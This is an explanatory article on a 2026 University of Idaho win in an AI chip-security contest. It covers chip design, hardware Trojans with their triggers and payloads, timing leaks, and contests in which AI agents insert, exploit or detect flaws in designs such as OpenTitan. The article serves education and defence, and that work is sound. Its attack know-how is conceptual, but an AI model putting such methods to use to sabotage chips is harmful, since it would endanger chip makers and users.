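# The University of Idaho's 2026 win in an AI chip security contest

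## How a chip is designed and where its security can fail

On 16 October 2026, the University of Idaho announced that one of its teams had won first place in a global contest on AI and the security of chip designs. In its press release, which Targeted News Service redistributed, the university credited the win to Lloyd Alcorn, an electrical engineering undergraduate.

Going by the university's description, the contest concerned the use of AI to make chip designs secure, whatever the finished chip is for. Many people would take the headline's phrase, "AI Chip Security Challenge", to mean the security of the chips that AI models run on, which journalists covered the same autumn. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that attackers can tamper with the hardware under major AI models so that chatbots give users faulty and dangerous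 answers. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, wrote about memory exploits on graphics processors, ways around the protections in server firmware, and counterfeit chips. What an AI tool for securing chip designs has to look for depends on how engineers make a chip and who handles the design along the way.

### One circuit from specification to factory

A password checker is a convenient example because it is small and protects something valuable. Most chips have a debug port, usually of a type called JTAG, through which an engineer can halt the processor and read or change what is in memory. *CWE-1191*, an entry in a public catalogue of security weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, warns that almost everything inside a device may be reachable this way. Manufacturers therefore typically require some form of authentication to use the port. A password checker compares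 the password it receives with what it expects and opens the port only if they match. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) includes faulty protection of this kind.

The chip company's architects begin by writing a specification of what the circuit must do, such as keeping a port locked until it receives the correct 512-bit password. They also choose which ready-made blocks to buy from other firms. The typical danger at this stage is leaving out a security requirement. MITRE's example comes from the 2021 edition of HACK@DAC, a contest whose organisers plant security flaws in a system on a chip (SoC), a single chip that holds processors, memory and the other components of a computer. The password checker in that design doesn't limit wrong guesses, so an attacker can keep trying. If the specification doesn't include a limit, the circuit still meets it. The corrected version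 counts wrong guesses and refuses further passwords after three.

Hardware engineers then turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip as data moving between storage elements on each clock tick. They either write the RTL directly in a language such as Verilog or write code closer to ordinary software and have a program generate the RTL. In the checker, the password arrives in a storage element. Over the following ticks, the circuit computes a hash of the password, then compares it with the expected hash. A hash is a fixed-length value that changes completely if a single bit of the password changes.

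A small coding error can defeat this protection. In another of MITRE's examples from the 2021 design, the code passes on only the lowest 32 bits of the password and fills the other 480 with zeros. An attacker then has to search 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, instead of 2^512, a number with 155 digits. At an assumed rate of 100,000 guesses a second, the search takes at most twelve hours.

Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. The checker's comparison becomes 256 small gates, one for each pair of bits in the two 256-bit fingerprints, and a tree of gates that combines their outputs into a single "match wire". When the match wire carries a 1, the port opens. Industrial SoCs have hundreds of thousands to millions of wires and up to tens of millions of connections, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion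 in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025). Because a netlist that size is too long for engineers to read through, they use equivalence checking, in which software compares the netlist with the RTL and reports anything that synthesis changed.

A chip's security depends heavily on the software used to design it. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) studied how an attacker could alter a chip without touching the design company's own code, by tampering with a design tool or an open-source library inside it. They derived 717 possible attacks from combinations in a classification, not from actual incidents, and rated 60 of them highly feasible. They carried out three of the attacks on a set of open-source tools.

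An attacker can also tamper with the gates themselves. Synthesis software picks them from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for a gate or a storage element, and the library may come from an outside vendor. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) presents a method for hiding malicious circuitry inside such a cell. The netlist still shows the gate with its usual name in its usual place, so a reviewer working from the netlist has no reason to suspect it.

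In the next stage, physical design, engineers at the chip company or a contractor use software to place every gate, route the wires and confirm that signals arrive on time. They also add test structures such as scan chains, which let a tester shift out the contents of the storage elements one after another. Hashmat and colleagues point out that tampering at this stage could leave a hidden debug port. If this second port has no lock, an attacker can use it to bypass the password checker.

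The design process produces a layout file, which holds only the shapes of the transistors and metal, layer by layer. Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* illustrates how hard such a file is to interpret. In August 2026 the trading firm published the layout of a small chip, without a netlist or signal names, and invited readers to work out what the chip did by reverse-engineering it.

Most design companies no longer own a state-of-the-art factory, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They send the layout to an outside foundry, which makes the chips using a set of masks that work like stencils for each layer. The foundry, a rogue process engineer or someone who intercepts the file could insert or swap cells. An inspector can compare a finished chip with its layout in full detail only by stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. Factories also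 introduce defects by accident, and MITRE lists defects in security-sensitive logic as a separate weakness. A defect that held the match wire permanently at 1 would leave the port open on that one chip, even if the design was correct.

### Mistakes, Trojans and leaks

The 480 zeros were planted for the HACK@DAC contest to imitate an accidental flaw. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip design that does harm when a chosen condition is met. Engineers call the condition the trigger and the harm the payload.

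Suppose someone at a supplier wants a way into every chip that uses the checker. The saboteur adds a small group of gates that checks incoming passwords for a trigger, a value only the saboteur knows. When that value arrives, the gates deliver the payload by forcing the match wire to 1, which opens the port even though the fingerprints differ. On every other input the circuit behaves as before, so a tester who tries a few thousand passwords will almost certainly see a healthy checker. A more careful saboteur might use a sequence as the trigger, such as two specific wrong passwords in a row, or choose a less noticeable payload, such as sending the secret out bit by bit through a rarely used pin.

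A Trojan differs from a mistake only in intent, which can't be determined from a netlist. A saboteur could also have written the line with the 480 zeros and then called it a mistake. Finding a Trojan takes a more thorough search, though, because mistakes can occur anywhere, while a saboteur chooses the place that tests are least likely to reach.

A circuit can also give the right answer every time and still leak its secret. For example, a simpler checker might compare the password itself, one byte at a time, and stop at the first wrong byte. A guess whose first byte is correct then takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker can therefore try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. For a 64-byte (512-bit) password, this takes at most 64 × 256 = 16,384 guesses. MITRE's *CWE-1254* covers this weakness and recommends comparing everything in one operation.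 Hashing the password first also defeats the attack, because a nearly correct guess no longer produces a nearly correct hash. Specialists can misjudge where such leaks arise. In 2024, MITRE withdrew a hardware code example from the entry as inaccurate after an engineer at the security firm Cycuity reported problems with it.

Power use can leak a secret as well. A gate draws extra current when its output switches between 0 and 1, so the current a chip draws while handling a password depends slightly on the password's bits. An attacker with a probe can repeat the measurement thousands of times and average out the noise. Designers counter this by mixing the secret with random numbers or evening out the chip's power use. Neither kind of leak shows up in a test that checks only whether the port opens for the right password.

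### Repairing silicon and trusting other people's blocks

A chip company can correct the 32-bit mistake in its RTL as quickly as a software company can send out an update, but the correction helps only the chips it has yet to make. Mell and Bojanova (2024), in *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, note that many hardware bugs are hard to resolve because they are in the silicon itself. A true repair requires new masks, another production run and a replacement part for every customer. Firmware can sometimes work around the problem, for example by switching off the debug port, but then the port can't be used. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, a survey of the field, write that the first step is to identify what on the chip needs protecting. If engineers do this late, security fixes often slip until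 after manufacture, when they cost far more.

Mell and Bojanova describe 98 ways in which hardware security can fail. Yet as of February 2024 they counted only 131 hardware entries in the main public list of known vulnerabilities, which grows by more than 25,000 entries a year. The list includes only flaws that someone has found and published, and hidden flaws in silicon are hard to find, so the low count is weak evidence that chips are secure. They also note that engineers create chips with software, and that delivered software can have up to 25 bugs per thousand lines.

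An SoC is also harder to trust because its makers combine their own blocks with blocks from other vendors. The blocks share wiring and often memory. DAC, the chip design conference that hosts HACK@DAC, says it holds the contest partly because a critical flaw in any one block can undermine the trustworthiness of the whole chip.

How well a buyer can inspect a block depends on whether the vendor supplies RTL or a finished layout. The buyer's engineers can at least read RTL, but with a layout they are in much the same position as Jane Street's puzzle solvers. Either way, they normally have no clean copy for comparison, because the vendor's version is the only one. Equivalence checking does not help, since it tests only whether the netlist matches the RTL and will pass a Trojan that is already in both.

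### Simulation, proof and AI

Simulation means running a chip design in software on chosen inputs to see whether it behaves as specified. For example, an engineer feeds the checker the right password and several wrong ones, and watches the match wire. Simulation doesn't show how the design behaves on inputs that nobody tried.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design satisfies a stated property for every input the model allows. An engineer might ask for a proof that the port never opens while the fingerprints differ. The Trojan violates that property, and the software can output the password that triggers it. The checker with the 480 zeros satisfies the property because its fingerprints match whenever the port opens. But those fingerprints cover only 32 bits of the password. To catch this flaw, an engineer has to think of another property, that every bit of the password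 affects the fingerprint.

Much of the work in checking a design is thinking of what to check, and researchers hope that AI can take over part of it. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text and code that can read and write both. Given a specification and the RTL, it can suggest what needs protecting, write tests and draft properties for a proof. But it can easily produce a property that looks right and doesn't rule anything out. Hasan and colleagues warn that a generated property is useful only if it compiles, runs correctly and constrains the design.

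An AI agent is an LLM set up to run tools, read the results and choose its next step with little human help. Hasan and colleagues tried an automated workflow of this kind on part of NVDLA, Nvidia's openly published design for a processor that runs AI models. They chose a module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the processor. The workflow listed what needed protection, selected the threat of a request from a source without the right privileges, and produced tests for simulation. The module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to their destinations without checking the sender's privileges. The other request went to an unused address.

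The team rightly limits its claim to the module, because the missing check does no harm if another block on the chip filters requests before they arrive. But if the module's engineers and the other block's engineers each assumed that the other group would do the filtering, untrusted software or hardware that can reach the module can reconfigure the processor.

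## What the University of Idaho won

It is unconfirmed which contest Lloyd Alcorn won. In its headline, the university calls it a "Global AI Chip Security Challenge", which may be a description rather than a title. In the subheading, it uses the phrase "world's largest chip design competition". It names no organiser in either. Searches found no organiser's results page or newspaper report that mentions Alcorn, so the only source for the first place is the university. That isn't a reason to doubt it, but it leaves unclear what Alcorn had to do to win.

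Alexiss Turner's announcement for the university, as reproduced by Targeted News Service, begins "For nearly a month, Lloyd Alcorn did not touch grass". "Touching grass" is internet slang for going outside and away from a screen. The line suggests weeks of intense work, though the contest may have been longer or shorter.

It is also unclear whether Alcorn, the only confirmed participant, worked alone. The headline credits a "team", which could mean that Alcorn had teammates or an adviser, or simply entered on the university's behalf. The story on the university's website includes a photograph of two men working at laptops, but the caption doesn't name them.

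At least two 2026 contests look like possible matches. The Design Automation Conference's *GenAI Chip Hackathon* (2026) had a month-long online phase, and the Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) was about AI and chip security. But a similar length or theme is weak evidence, and nothing ties Alcorn to either one. Neither contest's rules can be assumed to apply to the win, and the tasks were very different. Entrants in the hackathon used AI to design and check chips, while those in the Texas A&M challenge built AI agents to attack them.

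The winning method is unknown too. A useful account would cover which AI tools Alcorn used, what input they received (such as a specification, RTL code or a netlist), what they produced, how the output was checked, and how much of the work Alcorn did by hand. Having an AI agent find a flaw and demonstrate it in simulation without help would be a much stronger result than having a chatbot list twenty possible flaws for an engineer to check, but either could be part of a winning entry.

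The scoring rules, the number of entrants, the prize and the final scores are also missing. Without the scores, first place shows only that Alcorn's entry beat the others. In a contest with 20 planted flaws, for example, the winner might have found 19 or only six.

The claim that this was the "world's largest chip design competition" is hard to test without knowing which contest it was. For comparison, the AI Hardware Design League, in which students design a secure processor, drew 604 students in 108 teams for its 2025–26 season, according to the University of Arizona's *AI Hardware Design League doubles size* (2026). A contest with fewer entrants could not be the largest by headcount, although its organiser might be counting something else, such as countries or prize money.

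Universities are fairly free with claims that a contest is the largest of its kind. UC Davis calls HACK@DAC the world's largest hardware capture-the-flag competition, in which teams hunt for security flaws in a chip design. In a staff profile, the University of Idaho calls Hello:CTF, which one of its assistant professors won in March 2025, the largest hardware security competition. The "CTF" in Hello:CTF also stands for capture the flag, so the two claims can't both be true by the same measure of size.

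## How contests test AI on chip security

Entrants do very different work in different contests on AI and chip security. In HACK@DAC, teams look for flaws that the organisers have planted in a chip design. Students in the AHA! Challenge use AI to hide hardware Trojans in a design and then to find those of rival teams, according to *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, the call for entries from the IEEE HOST symposium. *AI Hardware Attack* describes a related challenge at CSAW, New York University's annual cybersecurity event, where teams use AI to make sound designs insecure. The Texas A&M challenge is for AI agents that attack designs on their own. Of these contests, only the AI Hardware Design League involves no attacks, and its students build a secure processor.

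| Contest | Design | Time allowed | Use of AI | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACK@DAC 2025 | OpenTitan with planted flaws | Seven weeks, then a 48-hour final | Optional, like any other tool | Teams from universities and industry |
| AHA! Challenge 2026 | An open-source design | One week to attack, one week to detect | Required for every Trojan and every detection | Up to four students and an adviser |
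| CSAW 2025 | An encryption block, then OpenTitan | Three months, then about three weeks | Required, with complete logs | Up to four students and an adviser |
| Texas A&M challenge 2026 | Several benchmark designs, from RTL to netlist | Three to five weeks to qualify, then one to three weeks | Agents do the work with minimal human help | Researchers and engineers from universities and industry |
| AI Hardware Design League 2025–26 | A secure processor of the team's own | October to May | Expected, and teams hand in all their prompts | University and community college students |

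OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the part of a device that protects its keys and checks that the device starts up with genuine software. Some entries in the table are approximate because the organisers contradict themselves. The Texas A&M SETH Lab gives two dates for some of its deadlines. IEEE HOST promises "small benchmark circuits" in one place and a large open-source project in another. The difference matters because a Trojan is much easier to spot in a small circuit.

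### Finding planted flaws

HACK@DAC has taken place every year since 2018 and is part of the HackTheSilicon series. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), written by people who help to run the series, reports 15 contests and more than 1,600 participants. In *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (2025), Kanuparthi and Khattri describe how they and their fellow organisers prepare a design. They take an open-source SoC, add protections that commercial chips have, such as a lock on the debug port, and then insert flaws based on ones found in real products. Some flaws appear several times in slightly different forms, so that the judges can see whether a team's tool catches every instance.

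For each flaw, a team writes a report like one a researcher would send to a manufacturer, giving the flaw's severity, its effect and a proposed repair. According to DAC, the score depends on how many flaws a team finds, how severe they are, whether the team exploits them, and how much of the work it automates. Kanuparthi and Khattri write that judges award more points for new tools at design automation conferences and more for working exploits at security conferences.

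In the early years, teams read the code by hand and ran simulations. From 2021, some used formal verification and fuzzing, which feeds a design large numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to Kanuparthi and Khattri, most teams in 2024 and 2025 used AI for every flaw they submitted, and in 2025 most of the research teams had custom-trained LLMs.

Four doctoral students from the University of Florida and George Mason University won in 2025, as the University of Florida's *First Place Win in HACK@DAC Competition* (2025) reports. UC Davis came third with a partly automated AI system for finding and confirming flaws. Neither the University of Florida nor UC Davis says how many flaws its team found. The winners and their advisers later explained their methods in some detail in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), which covers the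 2024 and 2025 contests and a sister event.

They split the chip into modules and picked out those that handle keys, privileges or debug access. For each of these modules, they chose plausible types of weakness and asked an LLM, GPT-4o, whether the code showed any of them. If it reported one, they had it write a property that the correct circuit would satisfy. They then tested the property with conventional simulation or formal verification, because LLMs often get details such as clock timing wrong.

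Paria and colleagues give three examples of flaws they analysed this way. The first was a fixed setting that could disable masking, which uses random numbers to protect an encryption block against power measurements. The second allowed software to read a secret key, and the third meant an error could trigger the erasure of secrets at the wrong time. The team also lists the second and third among its formal verification finds, and it found the erasure flaw again in a routine check of coding style. The team deliberately used each method to guide the others, which is sensible in a contest but means that nobody can tell from the win how much the LLM contributed.

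A more basic problem with HACK@DAC as a test of AI is that the original OpenTitan code is public, so anyone can compare it with the contest version and see what the organisers changed. The organisers used to rely on written reports to show that a team understood a flaw, but LLMs can now write those too.

Rostami and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 flaws from three 2025 contests. A detector that saw only the differences between the altered and original code found 83% of the flaws. Three others, which received the altered code and could look up related code from the original project, found 75% to 77%. The team then had an LLM rewrite the designs by renaming signals, rearranging logic and adding harmless changes, and used equivalence checking to confirm that each design still behaved the same way.

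After the fullest rewriting, the first detector found 54% of the flaws, and the share of its reports that were correct fell from 67% to about 16%. On a design with 50 flaws, it would report roughly 42 real flaws and 20 false ones before the rewriting, and 27 real flaws and 150 false ones after it. An engineer might be willing to check the first list, but checking the second would take far more work and still miss nearly half the flaws.

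Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models mostly compared text and did little reasoning about security. The many false reports support this conclusion, since the harmless changes seem to have confused the detectors. However, all four detectors had some access to the original. A detector with no access would have tested the claim more directly and better matched the situation of a company checking its own new chip, which has no earlier clean version.

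### Adding Trojans and hunting for them

The AHA! Challenge has a red team week, when students attack chip designs, and a blue team week, when they detect attacks. In 2026 the red team week ran from 12 to 18 April. The AI had to write every Trojan and make any changes to the surrounding code. Students could paste the AI's code into the design but could not edit it. They also submitted their tool's source code and a log of every exchange with it, and the judges scored the tool as well as the Trojans.

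In the blue week, each team received every rival's copy of the design, with that rival's Trojans in it, so teams knew that every copy was infected. Someone inspecting a real chip doesn't know whether it is infected, and most designs they inspect are presumably clean. A contest without clean designs can't measure a detector's false alarm rate, the share of clean designs that it wrongly flags. A tool that called every design infected would have been right every time, although it would still have had to locate the Trojans to be useful.

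The format also allows the same shortcut as HACK@DAC. If five rivals each altered a different part of one design, a tool could find each Trojan by looking for places where one copy differs from the other four. An AI tool that did this would comply with the rule that AI must do the detecting, but it wouldn't help a buyer who has only one copy.

IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* (2026) lists a team called Probably Secure in first place but gives no scores or count of Trojans hidden or found. Such a count would need careful interpretation because a blue team's results depend on how well its rivals hid their Trojans.

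CSAW's 2025 contest had no blue team. Its first task was to add Trojans to a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, at three levels of difficulty. Grading software checked that the altered circuit still did its normal job. Judges then checked that teams had followed the rules and gave extra points for merits such as the "most creative use of AI". CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) lists a team from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur as the winner, again without scores.

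The final was harder. Teams had to use AI to add vulnerabilities to OpenTitan and exploit them, while showing that the design still passed its standard tests. Any entry that met those conditions showed that a sabotaged OpenTitan can pass the tests.

Contest results are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025) describes how one of the two third-placed teams worked. The students first read the documentation and RTL to locate secrets, sources of randomness and alarm signals. They looked for suspicious code and formed hypotheses about what might leak. LLMs drafted test code and templates for bugs, which the students reviewed by hand before running simulations. The team found four exploitable bugs and built working Trojans. The rules required entrants to complete every challenge with AI tools, but by this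 account people made most of the important decisions.

The logs could show how typical that was. Teams had to submit every conversation with a model, and CSAW announced before the final that it intended to open-source all results. A researcher could use them to check how often a student corrected the AI or supplied the idea that made an attack work.

### What the judges reward

The Texas A&M challenge at DAC 2026 addressed human help by making autonomy a grading criterion. Agents could identify flaws, insert Trojans, or defeat obfuscation, which disguises a netlist so that outsiders can't work out what it does. To qualify, a team submitted a two-page abstract on its agent's structure and attack strategies. Finalists submitted their code and gave a live demonstration, with a dashboard showing the agent's reasoning, tool use and successful attacks in real time.

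The judges graded attack success rate, autonomy, generality across designs and types of attack, the quality of the dashboard, and innovation. The lab gives no weights for the five and lists no winners, but a made-up example shows how much the weights matter. Two agents face the same 20 flaws. Agent A exploits 18 of them, but its team often has to step in, and it does well on only one kind of design. Agent B exploits 12 without help on several kinds of design. The judges might mark them like this, out of ten:

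| Criterion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 9 |
| Generality | 5 | 8 |
| Dashboard | 6 | 8 |
| Innovation | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 38 |

If all five criteria have equal weight, Agent B wins comfortably despite exploiting a third fewer flaws. If the other four criteria share the remaining marks equally, Agent A wins only when the success rate counts for more than half of the total. An agent can also have a higher success rate while finding fewer flaws. Nine successes in ten attacks give a rate of 90%, while 30 successes in 50 attacks give a rate of 60%, despite being more than three times as many.

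These are reasonable things to reward. An agent that works alone on an unfamiliar design may well be more useful than one that needs an expert's help. But a good dashboard doesn't affect how easy a chip is to attack, and readers can't tell from a first-place finish how much the dashboard counted toward the score.

NDSS's *Call for Competition Challenges* describes a hardware contest with a much simpler rule for winning. Student teams at a 2026 workshop would each have four hours to question an LLM about netlists containing Trojans, and the team that correctly detected the most Trojans would win.

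In the AI Hardware Design League, a contest to design a secure processor, judges score designs on test results and on power, performance, area and security, according to the University of Arizona's rules. With this mixed scoring, the best overall design is not necessarily the most secure. For 2025–26, the university gave the award for best overall design to San Francisco State University and the award for most secure design to Ankara Yıldırım Beyazıt University in Turkey.

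San Francisco State University's *SFSU Student Team Earns Top Honors at AI-HDL* (2026) describes how students built an AES encryption engine and took it from RTL to a finished layout. It highlights timing and layout achievements, such as a 3.7-nanosecond gain from splitting the encryption rounds into stages. The project is substantial student engineering, but these achievements are little evidence of whether the design would withstand an attack.

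The league tests AI working with people, not on its own. Sean Rice, who won the first season with a chip for a digital watch, told KGUN 9, a local television station, that he asked the AI why something might not be working, got a suggestion and then implemented it. Teams must hand in every prompt, so judges at least have a way to follow such exchanges.

Lloyd Alcorn's first place could rest on any mix of criteria like these.

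### A software contest with a full record

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) shows how much more information about a contest can be made public. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Entrants built systems to find and repair flaws in software written in C and Java, so the results don't apply directly to chips. AIxCC (2025) published a guide to procedures and scoring in June 2025, two months before the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later analysed the final using the finalists' code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams.

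Seven finalists, out of 42 teams, entered systems that worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credit. Five projects lacked the test programs the systems needed and didn't count towards the scores. The analysis covers the other 48, which contained 63 planted flaws.

Teams earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a working repair. They also received smaller rewards for judging other tools' warnings correctly, and a bonus or penalty for linking related findings. Late answers lost up to half their value, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's total. According to Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the scores, a team called 42-b3yond-6ug came second at finding flaws, with 70.1 points to the winner's 79.6, but finished sixth overall. It scored only 14.2 points for repairs,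 against the winner's 171, because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them.

The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. The timeline suggests that its lead came more from reliability than from its AI being better at finding and fixing flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, were competitive early on, but their systems stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate answers.

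Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34. Together, the finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed, many in code that accepts only input in a complicated format, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of this gain to LLMs. Two basic AI agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 31 and 33 flaws. The comparison somewhat favors the simple tools, because the fuzzer worked only on parts of the software known to contain flaws and the repair agents received the inputs that triggered them, while the finalists had to find everything themselves. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying these basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

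People also checked the basic agents' repairs by hand. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were still wrong. Some, for example, stopped the crash without fixing its cause. A contest that graded repairs only by automatic tests would have counted these faulty repairs as successes.

The teams' logs were incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell which technique had solved a given flaw. Their analysis also isn't independent, because Zhang's co-authors include staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that coordinated the disclosure of previously unknown flaws found during the final. But all seven systems are public, and the researchers plan to release their data when DARPA permits, which would let others repeat the analysis.

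The organisers of the five chip contests have mostly published rules and names. TU Darmstadt's *HackTheSilicon @ DATE’25 Award Winners Announced!* (2025), about HackTheSilicon's event at another conference, is typical. It lists the members and advisers of the top three teams but gives no scores. A reader can conclude from such a notice that a team completed a known task under known rules and that the judges preferred its entry. That is informative, particularly when the task was as hard as sabotaging OpenTitan without failing its tests.

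The contest result doesn't show what the AI could do without people. The Texas A&M judges give credit for autonomy, but a team can make up for marks lost there with marks in other areas. DARPA's contest required autonomy for entry.

A win also does not show how the AI would handle an industrial design it has never seen. Most commercial RTL is secret, so contests have to use open designs, and an LLM's training data may well include OpenTitan's code. DARPA's organisers had the same problem with open-source software. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that no model could have learned the answers, but the programs containing them were public.

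The missing baseline is probably the easiest gap to fill. None of the five sets of rules includes a test of ordinary tools, or of engineers working without AI, on the same design. Finding 15 of 20 flaws with an LLM is less impressive if formal verification alone finds 14. Organisers could run a standard set of tools on each design before the contest and publish the score.

Contest results also go out of date as AI models improve. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (December 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Attacking a network is a different skill from reading RTL, but teams in chip contests often build on the same general-purpose models, so a result that relied on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably understates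 what a team could do now.

### Training and open benchmarks

The organisers run these contests only partly to measure AI. Kanuparthi and Khattri, who work on security at Intel, wanted outside researchers to pay more attention to accidental flaws in hardware. Academic conferences were concentrating on Trojans, and researchers had hardly any open hardware code with known flaws to study. HACK@DAC supplied some, and after each contest the organisers post the altered design with a full list of the flaws they planted. MITRE has used code from several editions, including the flawed password checkers, in its public catalogue.

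Researchers and companies now test their tools on these designs. Because the designs are shared and their flaws are known, testers can count the flaws a tool misses and the false reports it makes, and compare tools fairly. Otherwise, each group would probably test on small circuits with bugs it had added itself.

The contests are also meant to train people. NORDTECH (2024), a regional technology coalition that sponsored CSAW's AI contest, says that CSAW's competitions have trained more than 1,500 students in hardware security over two decades and that more than 20 institutions use teaching materials from them. More than ten former participants in CSAW's older hardware contest work at Intel. As a sponsor, NORDTECH has an interest in making the contests look successful, and the participants who joined Intel might have done so without the contest.

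Competing repeatedly seems to help. SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)* (2023) lists Sudipta Paria and Aritra Dasgupta on a team that shared third place, and two years later they were on the winning team. Kanuparthi and Khattri noticed the same pattern among universities that kept coming back. Teams tended at first to stick to their specialities, often the encryption blocks or the processor core, and learned over time to examine the whole chip.

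Publishing contest materials can make the benchmarks less reliable, because a model trained after a contest may have been trained on the list of planted flaws. Rostami and colleagues designed their rewriting software partly for such cases. It can disguise an old contest design while keeping the code readable enough for students to learn from, and organisers can set how much of the code to change. In their tests, rewriting 10% of the code cut the share of correct reports by about half.

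## What testing and proof can guarantee

Contest organisers know how many flaws they planted, but a chip company doesn't know how many its own design contains. When its engineers find none, they have to judge whether their search would have found a flaw if there were one.

Companies miss many design mistakes that nobody tried to hide. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on custom chip projects reported that their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA also reports that verification takes roughly half of project time. The company sells verification tools, so it has an interest in these findings. Some of the failures come from power, timing or firmware, but logic errors remain a major cause.

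### How long random testing takes

Suppose the saboteur's gates in the password checker check only 32 of the password's 512 bits, and open the port when those bits have one particular value. A random password has a 1 in 2^32 chance of matching, so a tester needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, which takes 72 minutes at a million tries a second. Checking 64 bits instead takes a few dozen more gates and raises the average time to about 585,000 years.

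If each test has a chance p of firing the trigger, the chance that at least one of N independent tests fires it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *COVERT* (2026) gives a version for tests with different chances. For the 32-bit trigger, the chance is 63% after 72 minutes and 95% after about 3.6 hours. A tester who never repeats a value fires the trigger in 36 minutes on average and at most 72 minutes.

These figures apply when the tester can set the watched bits directly, every value is equally likely, and a single value is enough to activate the trigger. A trigger that needs two particular 32-bit values in a row is about as hard to hit as one that needs a single 64-bit value.

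They also assume that the tester notices when the trigger fires. In an example from Popryho and colleagues, the trigger is any byte whose second half mirrors its first. One in 16 random bytes fits this pattern, so a test would hit the trigger almost at once. But the payload only stops a counter from resetting, so a tester would see nothing wrong unless a reset was due at that moment and the test checked the counter afterwards.

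### Aiming the tests

A trigger can monitor signals inside the chip instead of its inputs. Many stealthy Trojans monitor internal signals that rarely take a particular value, according to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*. For example, a gate's output might be 1 only when eight other wires all carry a 1, which happens in one random test out of 256 if the wires are independent. *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs* (2020) describes two ways to find these signals. Engineers can simulate random inputs and count how often each signal switches, or they can calculate the odds from the circuit's structure, starting at the inputs and working inwards.

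Engineers can greatly shorten the search if they know which signals rarely take a particular value. Suppose a trigger needs four such signals to take their rare values at once, and each does so in one random test out of 1,000. If the signals are independent, the trigger fires on average once in a trillion tests, or every 11.6 days at a million tests a second. If engineers can choose tests that bring each signal to its rare value one time in ten, the trigger fires once in 10,000 tests, or every hundredth of a second.

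*AdaTest* (2022) describes an older method, MERO, which generates tests until each rare signal has taken its rare value at least a set number of times. MERO can take impractically long and still misses many of the hardest triggers. The tester doesn't know which signals the saboteur picked, and 1,000 rare signals can form about 41 billion groups of four. One test can cover many groups, but in an example from *DETERRENT* (2022), the tester still needs up to 20 million tests to be sure of firing the trigger. *DETERRENT* uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward, to look for a small set of tests that fires as many triggers as possible.

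Researchers score such methods by trigger coverage, the share of a sample of Trojans that the tests activate. On one open-source processor, the tests in *COVERT* activated about 60% of the multi-step triggers in the part that fetches instructions. Such figures depend on the sample, which in this case included only triggers within a range of rarity that the researchers considered realistic. A saboteur can choose a rarer trigger. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that generating tests can't guarantee success, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rare signals.

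Chip companies usually use "coverage" to mean the share of code lines, signal changes or listed behaviours that their tests have exercised. The specification doesn't mention the Trojan's trigger, so a team can test every behaviour in it without ever trying the trigger. A report on signal changes is more useful because it would list the Trojan's output as a wire that never switched, but it would also list many harmless wires, such as those that handle rare errors. Paria and colleagues call for separate measures of whether tests have explored a chip's secrets, its changes of privilege and the ways someone might attack it.

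### Proving that a key stays inside

Formal verification doesn't depend on guessing the right input, but an engineer first has to state the property exactly. For example, to prove that "the key never reaches an output", it isn't enough to require that the output never equals the key, because a circuit could send the key out with every bit flipped, or one bit at a time.

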